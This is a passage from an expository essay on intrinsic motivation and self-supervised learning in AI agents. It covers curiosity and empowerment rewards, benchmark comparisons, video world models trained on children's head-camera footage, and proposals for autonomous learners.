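For a picture, the agent adds up the squared errors over all the features it tracks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried this in 54 environments with no explicit reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, one version of their agent collected more points than an agent acting at random, although it was not trained on points. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on, while losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore earned more reward by keeping the ball in play.

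The researchers suggest that this works because game designers are good at placing new things along the route to success. The curious agent could do worse than random play in games where the score had little to do with exploring.

Random network distillation is another way to measure how unfamiliar a picture is. A first network, whose connections the designer sets at random and never changes, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers:

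reward = (second network's output − first network's output)²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network makes small errors on pictures like those it has trained on and large errors on unfamiliar ones, so its error roughly indicates how often the agent has seen similar pictures. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. With no reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. With the game's reward added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

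### The noisy television

Surprise is a poor guide when part of the world is random. Suppose an agent can either pull a lever, which lights a lamp, or watch a television showing static. For simplicity, the lamp and the screen each have one pixel, with a brightness of 0 or 1. The lamp's pixel is always 1 after a pull, while the screen's pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability in every frame.

The world model starts by predicting 0.5 for both. Each pull of the lever halves the gap between the model's prediction and the truth, so it predicts 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, with squared errors of 0.25, 0.063 and 0.016. For the static, 0.5 is already the best possible prediction, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

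Learning progress rewards the improvement in the prediction instead of the error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

For the first pull, that is 0.25 − 0.063 = 0.188, after rounding. For the static it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

| | Lever, prediction error | Static, prediction error | Lever, learning progress | Static, learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First try | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 |
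| Second try | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Third try | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Total for 100 tries | 0.33 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns 75 times as much from the static as from the lever, so it learns to stay in front of the screen. A larger screen would increase the reward for watching static, with 10,000 pixels earning the agent 2,500 per frame. An agent rewarded for learning progress prefers the lever until it has learned what the lever does. After that, neither choice earns it any reward, so it has to look for something else it can learn, as older infants do when they lose interest in rattles.

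Information gain measures progress through the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

reward = the sum, over all possible explanations, of (new probability) × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose the agent thinks the lever is equally likely to light a red lamp or a blue one. When it pulls the lever and the red lamp lights, the probability of "red" rises from 0.5 to 1, so the gain is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit. A second pull adds nothing. Another frame of static also adds nothing once the agent knows the screen is random, because the frame doesn't change its beliefs about anything else.

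No agent can keep a probability for every possible explanation of a complicated world, so designers approximate. A common method is to train several world models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. If five models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an untried lever, the variance of their predictions is 0.08. After the models have trained on enough static, all five predict 0.5 and the variance is 0.

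Learning progress is also harder to measure in practice than in the example, because one frame of static can fit the prediction better than the last by chance. Hou and colleagues train an extra network to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would usually have made in the same situation. Their reward is that expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, if the noise follows a simple bell curve and certain other conditions hold.

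One experiment compared seven methods in MountainCar, where an agent drives a car in a valley. In a second version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting only features related to its own actions reached 91 per cent of the range of positions and speeds in the first version and 13 per cent in the second. Disagreement between models fell from 91 to 61 per cent, random network distillation from 46 to 28, and learning progress only from 77 to 67. Learning progress explored the most of the seven methods with the noise, but four of the others explored more without it.

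### Rewards for control

Other formulas reward an agent for influencing the world, much as White thought animals enjoy having an effect. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that the agent's choice of action can provide about what happens next. Belikov writes the quantity to maximise as a difference between two entropies:

information = H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)

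The first term is large when many different things could happen next, and the second is large when the outcome is hard to predict even if the agent's action is known. Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In the middle of the grid, its four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions bump into a wall and leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every action instead moved the agent to one of the same four squares at random, both terms would be 2 bits and its empowerment would be zero, because it couldn't influence where it landed.

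The weakness of empowerment is that a small area may already give an agent plenty of control. Belikov points out that the agent can stay in that area and switch between its reachable states.

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to longer stretches of behaviour. In the version that Benjamin Eysenbach and his colleagues published in 2019, the agent draws a skill number at random and acts on it for a whole episode. A second network looks at the states the agent visits and tries to guess the number:

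reward = log₂(probability the guesser gives to the right skill) − log₂(probability of drawing that skill)

With 50 skills, the agent earns log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits when the guesser is certain and right, and nothing when the guesser can only pick at random. To earn reward, the agent has to make skill 7 look different from skill 8, so one may become hopping and the other crawling, though the formula doesn't require either to be useful.

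### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Researchers had usually tested these formulas with different learning methods, which made the results hard to compare. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of the formulas in the same agent. Nine reward curiosity (surprise, uncertainty or learning progress), four reward visits to rare states, and eleven reward control. The agent, based on DreamerV3, learns a world model from experience and trains its policies on imagined sequences of events. The intrinsic reward determines what the agent does, and so what experience it collects, but doesn't otherwise affect what the world model learns.

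The first test used 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, which the agent sensed through measurements such as the positions of its joints. The agent explored for a million steps, following only its intrinsic reward, and the researchers then tested it on the task before it had practised. Many of the 24 intrinsic rewards produced agents that scored as well as one trained on the task's own reward, and curiosity did best overall. Although the agent hadn't pursued the task, the computer had recorded task rewards during exploration and used them to train a separate task policy inside the world model.

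The next test bears directly on premise 3, which says that what an agent learns from a specified reward transfers poorly. It used a simulated two-legged walker that can stand, walk or run with the same body. One agent spent its training being rewarded for standing. The others spent a million steps in the same simulation with one of the intrinsic rewards. Keller and colleagues then used each agent's world model to train new policies for walking and running, and measured the benefit of the intrinsic reward like this:

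gain = 100 × (score with the intrinsic agent's experience − score with the standing agent's experience) ÷ (score of an agent trained on the task itself)

Curiosity produced the largest gains, averaged over walking and running. Even when the walker saw its body only through a camera, the best intrinsic rewards produced scores that roughly matched or came close to those from training on the task itself. Rewards for control did much worse with the camera.

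A likely reason is that an agent rewarded for standing spends most of its time upright and nearly still, so its world model is trained on few strides. The reward for standing also helped shape that agent's world model directly, which may have narrowed it further. Whatever the reason, this is good evidence for part of premise 3, because an explicit reward for one task prepared the agent less well for related tasks than no explicit reward did. But the curious agents were maximising a reward too, so the experiment is stronger evidence against narrow rewards than against RL. It also didn't include an agent with explicit rewards for all three tasks, which might have transferred just as well.

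Results were more mixed for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. With random network distillation, the arm always succeeded at the microwave task, but none of the 24 rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one ever led to success with a particular burner.

Craftax, a fast version of the Minecraft-like game Crafter, was harder. The player has to gather materials and combine them into tools in the right order. After five million steps of exploration, the best agent scored 51 per cent as much as an agent trained on the game's reward. The researchers then let the agents practise the game itself for 500,000 steps. The agents kept their world model and recorded experience but started with a new task policy. The best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that practised from scratch for the same number of steps.

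The reward behind that result, Never Give Up, multiplies two kinds of novelty: how much a state differs from recent ones, and how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life, as measured by random network distillation. Keller and colleagues think the longer memory helps in a game where each tool depends on earlier ones. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, roughly six times as many, to match the score.

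That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps and the other agent 3.1 million. If a second task in the same world brought the same saving, the totals would be 6.0 and 6.2 million, so exploration would begin to save steps overall. Curiosity is therefore a poor way to learn one game quickly but a reasonable approach for an agent that will face many tasks, which is closer to an infant's situation.

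### Rewards that didn't help

Many of the 24 rewards added little. In Craftax, several rewards for control and for visiting rare states were no better than random exploration before practice, though they had beaten it in the 25 control tasks. More elaborate formulas often did worse than simple ones. The table shows the gains from exploring first, compared with learning from scratch. Each gain is a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task, averaged over nine combinations of task and world model.

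| Simpler reward | Gain | Related rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7 | With separately learned features (ICM) | 12.8 |
| | | Comparing actions with later states (C-TeC) | 0.8 |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8 | Two more complex estimates (MAX and CIG) | 18.0 and 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 | Combined with recent novelty (Never Give Up) | 23.8 |
| Distance from earlier states (APT) | −1.7 | With features learned by grouping states (Proto-RL) | 25.8 |

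With APT, the agent did slightly worse than if it hadn't explored at all, though the researchers had changed how APT learned its features. Proto-RL, which is based on the same idea, had the highest average in the table. Results can differ this much between similar methods, so a designer can't assume that a reward for novelty will help.

Keller and colleagues suspect that rewards for control perform worse because the information they depend on is hard to estimate from images. Their test may also be unfair to skill discovery, because the new task policies couldn't use the skills the agent had discovered. Practising a skill such as hopping helped only if it had improved the world model.

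In Craftax, training the task policy for longer inside the world model improved its score before real practice, up to a point, but made it learn less from real practice afterwards. The model was probably accurate about familiar situations and inaccurate about the ones needed to progress. With the walker, longer training inside the world model helped at both stages.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

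These experiments show how intrinsic rewards affect machines, but not whether people explore in a similar way. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared children, adults and agents in the game Crafter. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes after a short video about the controls. Nobody gave them a goal, and they saw no score. One group of agents received an intrinsic reward for visiting varied states and another for reaching the edge of familiar territory. A third received an explicit reward for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.

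Adults explored better than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar levels. Players took about five steps a second, so a full session was around 6,000 steps, while each agent trained for a million. The agents with the explicit reward also beat the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, and did about as well as adults on the average share of achievements per game. An explicit reward that covers a whole game can work better than a general formula for curiosity.

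The people already knew that trees give wood and that tools need materials, so their advantage over the agents can't all come from a better kind of curiosity. In the preprint, 92 per cent of the children had played video games and 77 per cent had played Minecraft.

The researchers also calculated how varied each player's experience was, how much new information it contained and how much control the player had discovered. Lidayan and colleagues report that all three measures rose with progress in the game, for both children and adults. In the preprint, only variety and control were consistently linked to progress. For people and agents, variety rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while control kept rising. The researchers interpret this as players first looking for new states and later for states they can control.

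This doesn't show that people were trying to increase any of these quantities. The calculation treats each new combination of materials and tools as a new state, so a player's experience automatically becomes more varied as they make more things. The total for control is also a sum over states, so it too tends to rise as a player progresses.

Children who talked to themselves expressed a goal, such as needing meat, in 21 per cent of their remarks, compared with 10 per cent for adults. The children who expressed goals more often also made more progress, with a correlation of 0.8, whereas asking questions made no difference. Only ten children talked enough for this analysis, and the researchers say a larger study has to confirm the result.

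### Agents that invent their own goals

Some artificial agents set their own goals, as a child does when deciding to get some meat. A common method is to choose goals by learning progress, so that the agent practises whatever it is improving at fastest. Suppose its success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent for stacking two blocks and from 20 to 45 per cent for stacking three, and has stayed at zero for stacking ten. The agent practises with three blocks because it has improved most at that. Once it has mastered three, it stops improving and becomes more likely to choose a harder goal.

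The designer still has to provide the possible goals, or a way of generating them, and a test for success. MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026) describes a study in which Poli and colleagues tested curiosity in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months and then built it into neural networks. The networks chose what to practise, but only from 20 cognitive tasks the researchers provided.

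For *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, on separate simulated islands for 30 hours. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received a description of themselves as curious and easily bored, the message "Begin" and automatic prompts to continue, but no list of goals and no intrinsic reward. The islands reset every hour, though each agent kept its notes.

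The agents built towers, arranged cubes into letters, went bowling with the rock and ran experiments. Nearly all discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. Six found that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four tasks and compared their results with those of 13 new copies that had no notes. On one task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest peak, and the new ones got 3.5. On another, eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two five-block towers. The two groups differed little on the fourth task, building the tallest tower.

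The researchers could trace some of the improvement to particular notes. When they deleted everything one agent had written about making cubes with the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly concluded that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that note. Another agent never learned to jump onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing pictures with cubes.

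Nobody scored what the agents did on the island, and the model's network didn't change, so the agents learned from their own activities without a reward. But they could think of bowling because the model had already learned about human games from text, and its developers had trained it further before the experiment. The study shows that a capable agent can set itself useful goals, but not how an agent without that background would come to do so.

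### What this does to premise 2

Premise 2 still applies to intrinsic rewards, because someone has to specify the formula. No single reward was best everywhere in Keller and colleagues' comparison, and a small change can ruin a formula. Belikov gives the example of a reward that links the agent's action to its current state instead of the next one. The agent could then score highly by always turning left in one room and right in another, even if turning achieved nothing. As with watching static, the agent would maximise its reward without learning what the designer wanted.

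Zhou and colleagues object that such an agent develops its knowledge only as far as that helps it collect reward. This is less true of curious agents like Keller and colleagues', whose world models learn by prediction from whatever the agent experiences. These agents can therefore keep knowledge that brings them no reward.

Their other objection, that the search stays tied to one environment, is harder to answer. They imagine an agent in a Minecraft-like forest that maximises its control by building a wooden fortress suited to the local ground. If the agent were then moved to a desert, general knowledge of materials and building would have been more useful. Keller and colleagues tested new tasks with the same body or in the same game, and Cloos and colleagues tested their agents on the island they had explored, so neither study answers the objection. Burda and colleagues found that curious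 agents could carry what they had learned to new levels of Super Mario Bros., but those levels were still in the same game. An infant has less of a problem because it will go on living in the world it explores.

Still, one short reward formula can serve for dozens of games. An agent can start learning how people behave before anyone defines what it means to comfort a friend, but it can't aim to comfort one until someone defines that or conveys it another way. Keller and colleagues' walkers could learn about their bodies without a reward for walking, but the researchers needed that reward to train a policy that walked.

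Premise 2 therefore still holds for RL alone, which by definition uses only explicit reward. It is a much weaker objection to RL in general, because researchers have been building agents with intrinsic rewards since at least 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for curiosity.

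## Learning by prediction, without rewards or labels

The curious agents in the last section chose their actions to earn an intrinsic reward, but their world models learned by predicting what happened. Some researchers leave out the agent and train a network by self-supervision alone. They hide part of the raw data, have the network predict the missing part, and use its errors to adjust its connections.

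A network can use what it learns this way for many later tasks, because many facts about the world help to fill gaps. If a video shows a ball rolling towards a chair, the network needs to pick up where the ball is, how fast it is moving and that the chair is in its way to predict the next frames well. The same information would help with tracking the ball or steering a robot round the chair. The agent rewarded for reaching the red door could ignore the key in the desk, but a network that ignored the key while learning to predict would make large errors whenever someone opened the drawer.

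Predicting every pixel also wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the fluttering of leaves. V-JEPA, a network from Meta, avoids this by predicting a summary of the hidden part of a video instead of its pixels. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor fills in the numbers for whatever is hidden. Training shapes the encoder too, so it can learn to drop the fluttering and keep the path of a ball.

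In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and treated its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The impossible video produced the larger error in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys test, where guessing would give 50. On two other tests the figures were 66 and 62 per cent. Even a version trained on 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys. On one of the harder tests, though, V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks at detecting violations involving collisions or solid objects. A network that predicted pixels stayed close to chance, which suggested that V-JEPA's success depended on predicting summaries.

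### Two frames and a few patches

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) went back to predicting pixels but changed the network's input. "Zero-shot" means their model does a task without any training or examples for it.

The model learns from pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The researchers divide each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels:

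error = average of (actual second frame − predicted second frame)²

The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second are useful mainly for showing what has moved. Suppose a mug slides to the right. One patch shows part of the mug in its new place, and several show that the table hasn't moved. The network can then copy the rest of the mug from the first frame and draw it further to the right.

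On 100 internet clips, revealing 1 per cent of the second frame's patches cut the model's error on the remaining patches by 65 per cent compared with revealing none, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by 90 per cent. Hiding 90 per cent of both frames during training, instead of splitting them unevenly, lowered the model's accuracy at judging depth from 94.2 to 71.8 per cent.

### Finding an object by nudging it

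The trained network only fills in frames. To find the outline of a mug in a photograph, Aw and colleagues ask it what would happen if part of the mug moved:

1. They use the photograph as the first frame.
2. They build a second frame that is almost entirely hidden. It shows one patch of the mug, moved 25 to 35 pixels to one side, and the corners of the picture, which stay where they were.
3. The network fills in the rest. If it has learned that the parts of an object move together, it draws the whole mug in the new position and leaves the table alone.
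4. They compare the photograph with the prediction and mark the pixels that moved.
5. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results into one outline.

The corners are there to show that the patch didn't shift because the camera turned. If the camera had turned, the whole scene would have shifted, including the corners.

The other tasks also work by changing the input slightly and comparing predictions. To follow a point between two frames, the researchers add a white dot to it in the first frame and see where the dot appears in the network's prediction of the second. To judge depth, they do the same with pictures from two cameras side by side, since near objects shift more between the two views than distant ones. For physics, they show the network where a hand has moved and have it predict what happens to the objects the hand touches.

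### Training on what children see

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, mostly at home. This is roughly three months of a child's waking life. The table gives results for networks with 170 million and 1 billion parameters.

| Task | Measure | Smaller | Larger | Best comparison system trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion between two frames | Points located correctly, % | 61.6 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
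| Depth | Farther of two points identified, % | 94.2 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Objects | Overlap with the true outline, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Simple physics | Outcomes predicted, % | 94–98 | 95–99 | None available |

An overlap of 0.50 means that if the true and predicted outlines each cover 100 pixels, only about 67 of them coincide. The larger model's lower depth score comes from only five of 103 test pairs. The motion result is impressive, although a system that could watch the whole video instead of two frames reached 74.5 per cent.

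The physics test is easier than it appears from its scores, because a prediction counts as right if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first. Moving the correct object roughly the right way is usually enough. By a stricter measure of how far things moved, the larger model was right in 98 per cent of cases where an object had to move as one piece and about 84 per cent where one object rested on another.

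The researchers then trained the model on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, made between 9 and 30 months of age. It did about as well on most tasks. It also did about as well when they trained it in a single pass through the recordings, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. This is closer to a child's situation than ordinary training, though networks often forget earlier material when they learn in order.

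These results answer one objection to the argument from infants, that a child's view of the world might contain too little information to learn much from without rewards or labels. They also show that a network can learn to pick out objects without any built-in knowledge of them, contrary to what strong versions of Spelke's view might suggest. But they don't show that infants learn this way.

People wrote the model's procedures for nudging patches and comparing predictions, so not everything in it is learned. With a simpler procedure that matched similar patches, the same trained network scored 52.6 per cent on motion instead of 61.6, and 0.42 on objects instead of 0.50. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built comparable procedures into the brain. If so, infants start with ways of using what they learn.

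### Watching without acting or remembering

The model can predict that a pushed mug will slide, but it has no policy for choosing actions, such as whether to push the mug. The researchers treat moving a patch as a substitute for an action and propose adding a policy in future work.

The training data still depended on someone's actions, however. The camera points wherever the child turns, and the child picks things up, carries them about and walks round them, so the model learned from views that the child's own movements had selected. The smaller network did better still, with 71.3 per cent on motion, after training on about 7,000 hours of internet video and research recordings, so the child's particular choices weren't essential. But people had also chosen what to film in that footage.

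The model also makes blurry predictions when the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is equally likely to end up at the left or the right pixel, and a pixel's brightness is 1 if it contains the ball and 0 otherwise. Predicting 1 on the left and 0 on the right gives a total squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. Predicting 0.5 for both always gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so training favours predicting two faint balls over one sharp one.

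The physics test used by Aw and colleagues leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists. They considered including it, but a model that sees two frames has almost no memory, so it could fail for that reason rather than because of a poor grasp of physics. This is a large omission from an account of infant learning, since Baillargeon's study with the swinging screen tested object permanence.

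Longer videos don't automatically solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, on simple animations in which a moving ball passes into a hidden area. They checked whether the network's prediction for that area looked more like a scene with the ball or one without it. In the main test of one version, the prediction looked more like a scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later.

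The failure came from the predictor rather than from prediction as a method. After 3,000 more training steps on animated balls in boxes, the network predicted that the ball was in the closed box in every scene, up from 5 per cent of scenes. Its IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but it rose as much after similar training without boxes. A high IntPhys score therefore seems to be weaker evidence of object permanence than it looks.

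*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) notes that Piaget thought object permanence develops gradually through acting on things. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three children and tested it on IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes. It scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on over 1.7 million hours of video scored only 52, while people score about 96. These results led Su and colleagues to a similar suspicion, that learning physics may take more than watching, and they suggest adding data about the child's movements.

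That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. The problem may lie partly in how researchers extract information from a network. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers to find the answer inside various video networks. The classifiers scored between 55 and 68 per cent on the same test, which is better than guessing but far below people.

### Whether text is a hidden label

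Language-model pretraining is self-supervised too, since the developers don't label the text. But people wrote most of that text, and a person who writes "The capital of Peru is Lima" has in effect supplied the answer "Lima".

Sutton regards next-word prediction as imitation. In his interview with Patel, he summarised the training data as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". In his view, a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that the model does predict what comes next, since it predicts the next word and then adjusts when the actual word is unexpected. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should say, not what the world does in response.

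A language model uses the same calculation to read and to write. When it reads, the next word is an event in its data, as the next frame is for a video network. When it writes, the word it predicts becomes its action, and it acts as a person would have. A model that predicts how mugs fall is harder to turn into a policy, because knowing where a mug will land doesn't specify what to do.

For the child learning "cup", a name counted as a label only when an adult made clear which object it referred to. Some text easily meets a similar condition. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found over 30 million pairs of translated passages, covering at least 44 languages, in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model whose developers hadn't deliberately given it translation examples. In smaller experiments, training on such passages substantially improved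 translation, though less for larger models. So PaLM had millions of labels for translation, although nobody had counted them as labels. Exam answers and captions probably serve as labels for other skills. But most sentences in a novel are only clues, because no one has marked what question they answer.

People also influence what a model learns by choosing what to record, as Lao (2026) argues about images in *Position*. Photographers put the subject in the middle of the frame, and web searches for "cup" tend to return cups with their handles to the right. Even without labels, these pictures reflect someone's decisions about which object matters and where it appears. Lao points to DINO, a family of image networks trained without labels. Their accuracy at recognising objects rose with more data when the pictures were centred on one object, but fell when the pictures were more general.

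Lao's point applies more strongly to text, because writers choose the words as well as the subject. They describe what they think is worth mentioning, in an order that makes sense, and leave out most of what a camera would record. A language model therefore learns from material that people have already selected and organized.

Pretraining on text doesn't require labels, but the knowledge in the text came from people, so it can't show that a learner could reach general ability without other people's answers. Video from cameras worn on children's heads is better evidence for that, since the children weren't trying to compose a picture. According to Aw and colleagues, most earlier methods did much worse on such video than on curated photographs, so their success had depended partly on the curation.

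### What a spectator can't find out

Suppose a father lowers a blind every evening and switches on a lamp at about the same time. In 100 clips of the room, the lamp is on in 48 of the 50 with the blind down and in two of the 50 with the blind up. A network trained on the clips learns a probability of 0.96 that the lamp is on when the blind is down, and 0.04 when it is up. It would learn the same probabilities if lowering the blind turned on the lamp through a hidden switch.

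A toddler who pulls the blind down at noon finds out which it is, because the lamp stays off. Statisticians distinguish the two cases like this:

P(lamp on | blind down) = 0.96

P(lamp on | do(blind down)) ≈ 0.04 at noon

The chance that the lamp is on when someone sees the blind down can differ from the chance that it is on when someone lowers the blind regardless of what else is happening. More evenings of video give a more precise estimate of the first chance but don't reveal the second.

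A learner can sometimes find out about causes just by watching, because videos often show other people's experiments. A video of a hand pushing a box, for example, shows a good deal about what pushing does. Aw and colleagues' model correctly predicted that moving one object doesn't move another if they don't touch. They call their nudging method "approximate causal inference". It is approximate because it changes the network's input and not the world. If they nudged the blind in a model trained on the father's evenings, the model would probably predict a lighted lamp.

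The spectator also can't choose what to see next. A network may be quite uncertain about the blind and still have to wait for a clip in which somebody lowers it at noon, whereas an infant can reach for the cord. If the recordings contain no such clip, training on them for longer won't help.

### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues propose combining three systems. System A learns by observing, as V-JEPA and language models do in pretraining. System B learns by acting, as in RL. System M, for meta-control, determines when to use each and what each should learn from.

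On their account, System A handles large amounts of data well and finds abstract patterns that help with many tasks. But people have to choose its data and design its gap-filling exercises, and what it learns isn't connected to any actions it could take. System B learns from the results of its own actions and can find solutions nobody has thought of. But it needs many attempts and depends on a well-specified reward, as premises 2 and 3 describe.

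Each system could supply much of what the other lacks. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation instead of millions of pixels. Dupoux and colleagues cite CURL, in which an agent learned Atari games from such descriptions about as well as an agent given hand-coded information about the game. System A can also group small movements into larger skills and supply a world model that lets System B plan before it acts. Its prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward for System B.

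System B can help System A learn by collecting better data. It may do this deliberately, by turning the head towards whatever System A predicts badly or by pulling the blind to see whether the lamp comes on. It may also do so by accident, as when a toddler crossing the room for a biscuit sees the table from several sides and System A can learn from those views.

According to Dupoux and colleagues, human engineers do the job of System M in today's AI. They decide to train a language model first on text and then with rewards, and they choose the data for both stages. The proposed System M would instead monitor a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, and connect the other parts accordingly. It might start exploration when uncertainty is high. During rest, it might disconnect the senses and let both systems learn from stored memories, much as the brain replays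 recent experience in sleep.

System M would not itself learn during the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues want a simulated evolution to design it, together with the starting state of the other two:

best design = the design φ that gives the lowest total loss over a whole life

Each φ specifies System M and the initial A and B. A and B then learn in a simulated environment under M's control, and the search keeps the designs that score well over a simulated lifetime. This resembles Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function for a simulated bird, but it searches over designs for the whole learner. People would still have to define the score and build the environments, so premise 2 would apply to the evolution instead of to each task.

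### What exists so far

Parts of this design already work. MuZero and the Dreamer agents combine a learned world model with learning from reward, mostly in games. Robot developers use networks pretrained on images, text or video to guide movement. Some RL agents replay the experiences they predicted least accurately, and others generate tasks at the edge of their ability. Both are functions of System M. In all of these systems, engineers fix the overall training procedure in advance.

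Nobody has built the complete architecture, and its inventors call it a blueprint. The evolutionary search may be the hardest part, because it must simulate an entire life to get one result. If each life took an hour to simulate, a million would take one computer about 114 years. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities were "probably decades away".

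*TFGN* (2026) presents a method for training language models on new material without making them forget what they learned before. It describes the method as the first version of Systems A and M at the scale of a large language model. The network predicts its own next internal state, and a controller uses the errors to decide which updates to allow. Its System A is narrower than the proposal's, which predicts the world. It has no System B, so it can't fetch its own data.

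Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that even the full proposal makes System B too passive, because directing attention only selects from sights and sounds that already exist. In the psychologist James Gibson's theory of perception, which the proposal cites, an animal's movements bring new things into view that nobody could have listed beforehand. The criticism applies to the example of choosing where to look, but it applies less well to the whole proposal, which also includes actions that change the world to reveal causes.

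Kalaitzidis's objection to the proposed tests is stronger. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing people and machines by how many tries they need to learn a new video game. Kalaitzidis replies that a system could match people on such a test without learning autonomously. GPT-6 Astra is nearly an example. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people, although its network didn't change during play and its developers had managed its earlier training. Either working out a game within one session counts as autonomous learning, or the number of tries doesn't measure autonomous learning.

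## Whether reward is enough after all

Dupoux and colleagues would make learning from reward one of three systems, but other researchers think reward can account for all of intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that perception, memory, language and every other ability we associate with intelligence all serve to get as much reward as possible. Sutton was one of the four researchers, and Satinder Singh had previously worked on the simulated bird that ate more worms when it also got a reward for neglected actions.

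The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward comes from not being hungry. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody needs to train its memory as a separate skill, because a squirrel that forgets where its nuts are goes hungry. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones and learn how to pick them up. To do really well, it would also have to follow conversations to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

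Silver and colleagues think many different rewards would be enough to produce general intelligence. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. It has to recognise pebbles and pick them up, but it could collect far more if it understood how tides move them, used vehicles, persuaded people to help and eventually ran a company that collects pebbles.

"Reward is enough" makes a separate conjecture about learning, that a powerful enough RL agent in a rich environment would acquire such abilities by trial and error. The paper gives no guarantee of how much experience this would take, so it is consistent with premise 3, that learning from reward can take a lot of experience.

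They do dispute that it has to transfer poorly. Researchers usually test transfer by moving an agent from one task to another. An animal has a single lifelong task, but it meets new trees every day, gets injured and lives through droughts, so it has to apply old lessons to new situations to do well. The agent that only had to reach the red door could ignore the key to the blue one. If it had to live in that house for years, with locks that jammed and owners who moved the furniture, it might lose a lot of reward by ignoring the key.

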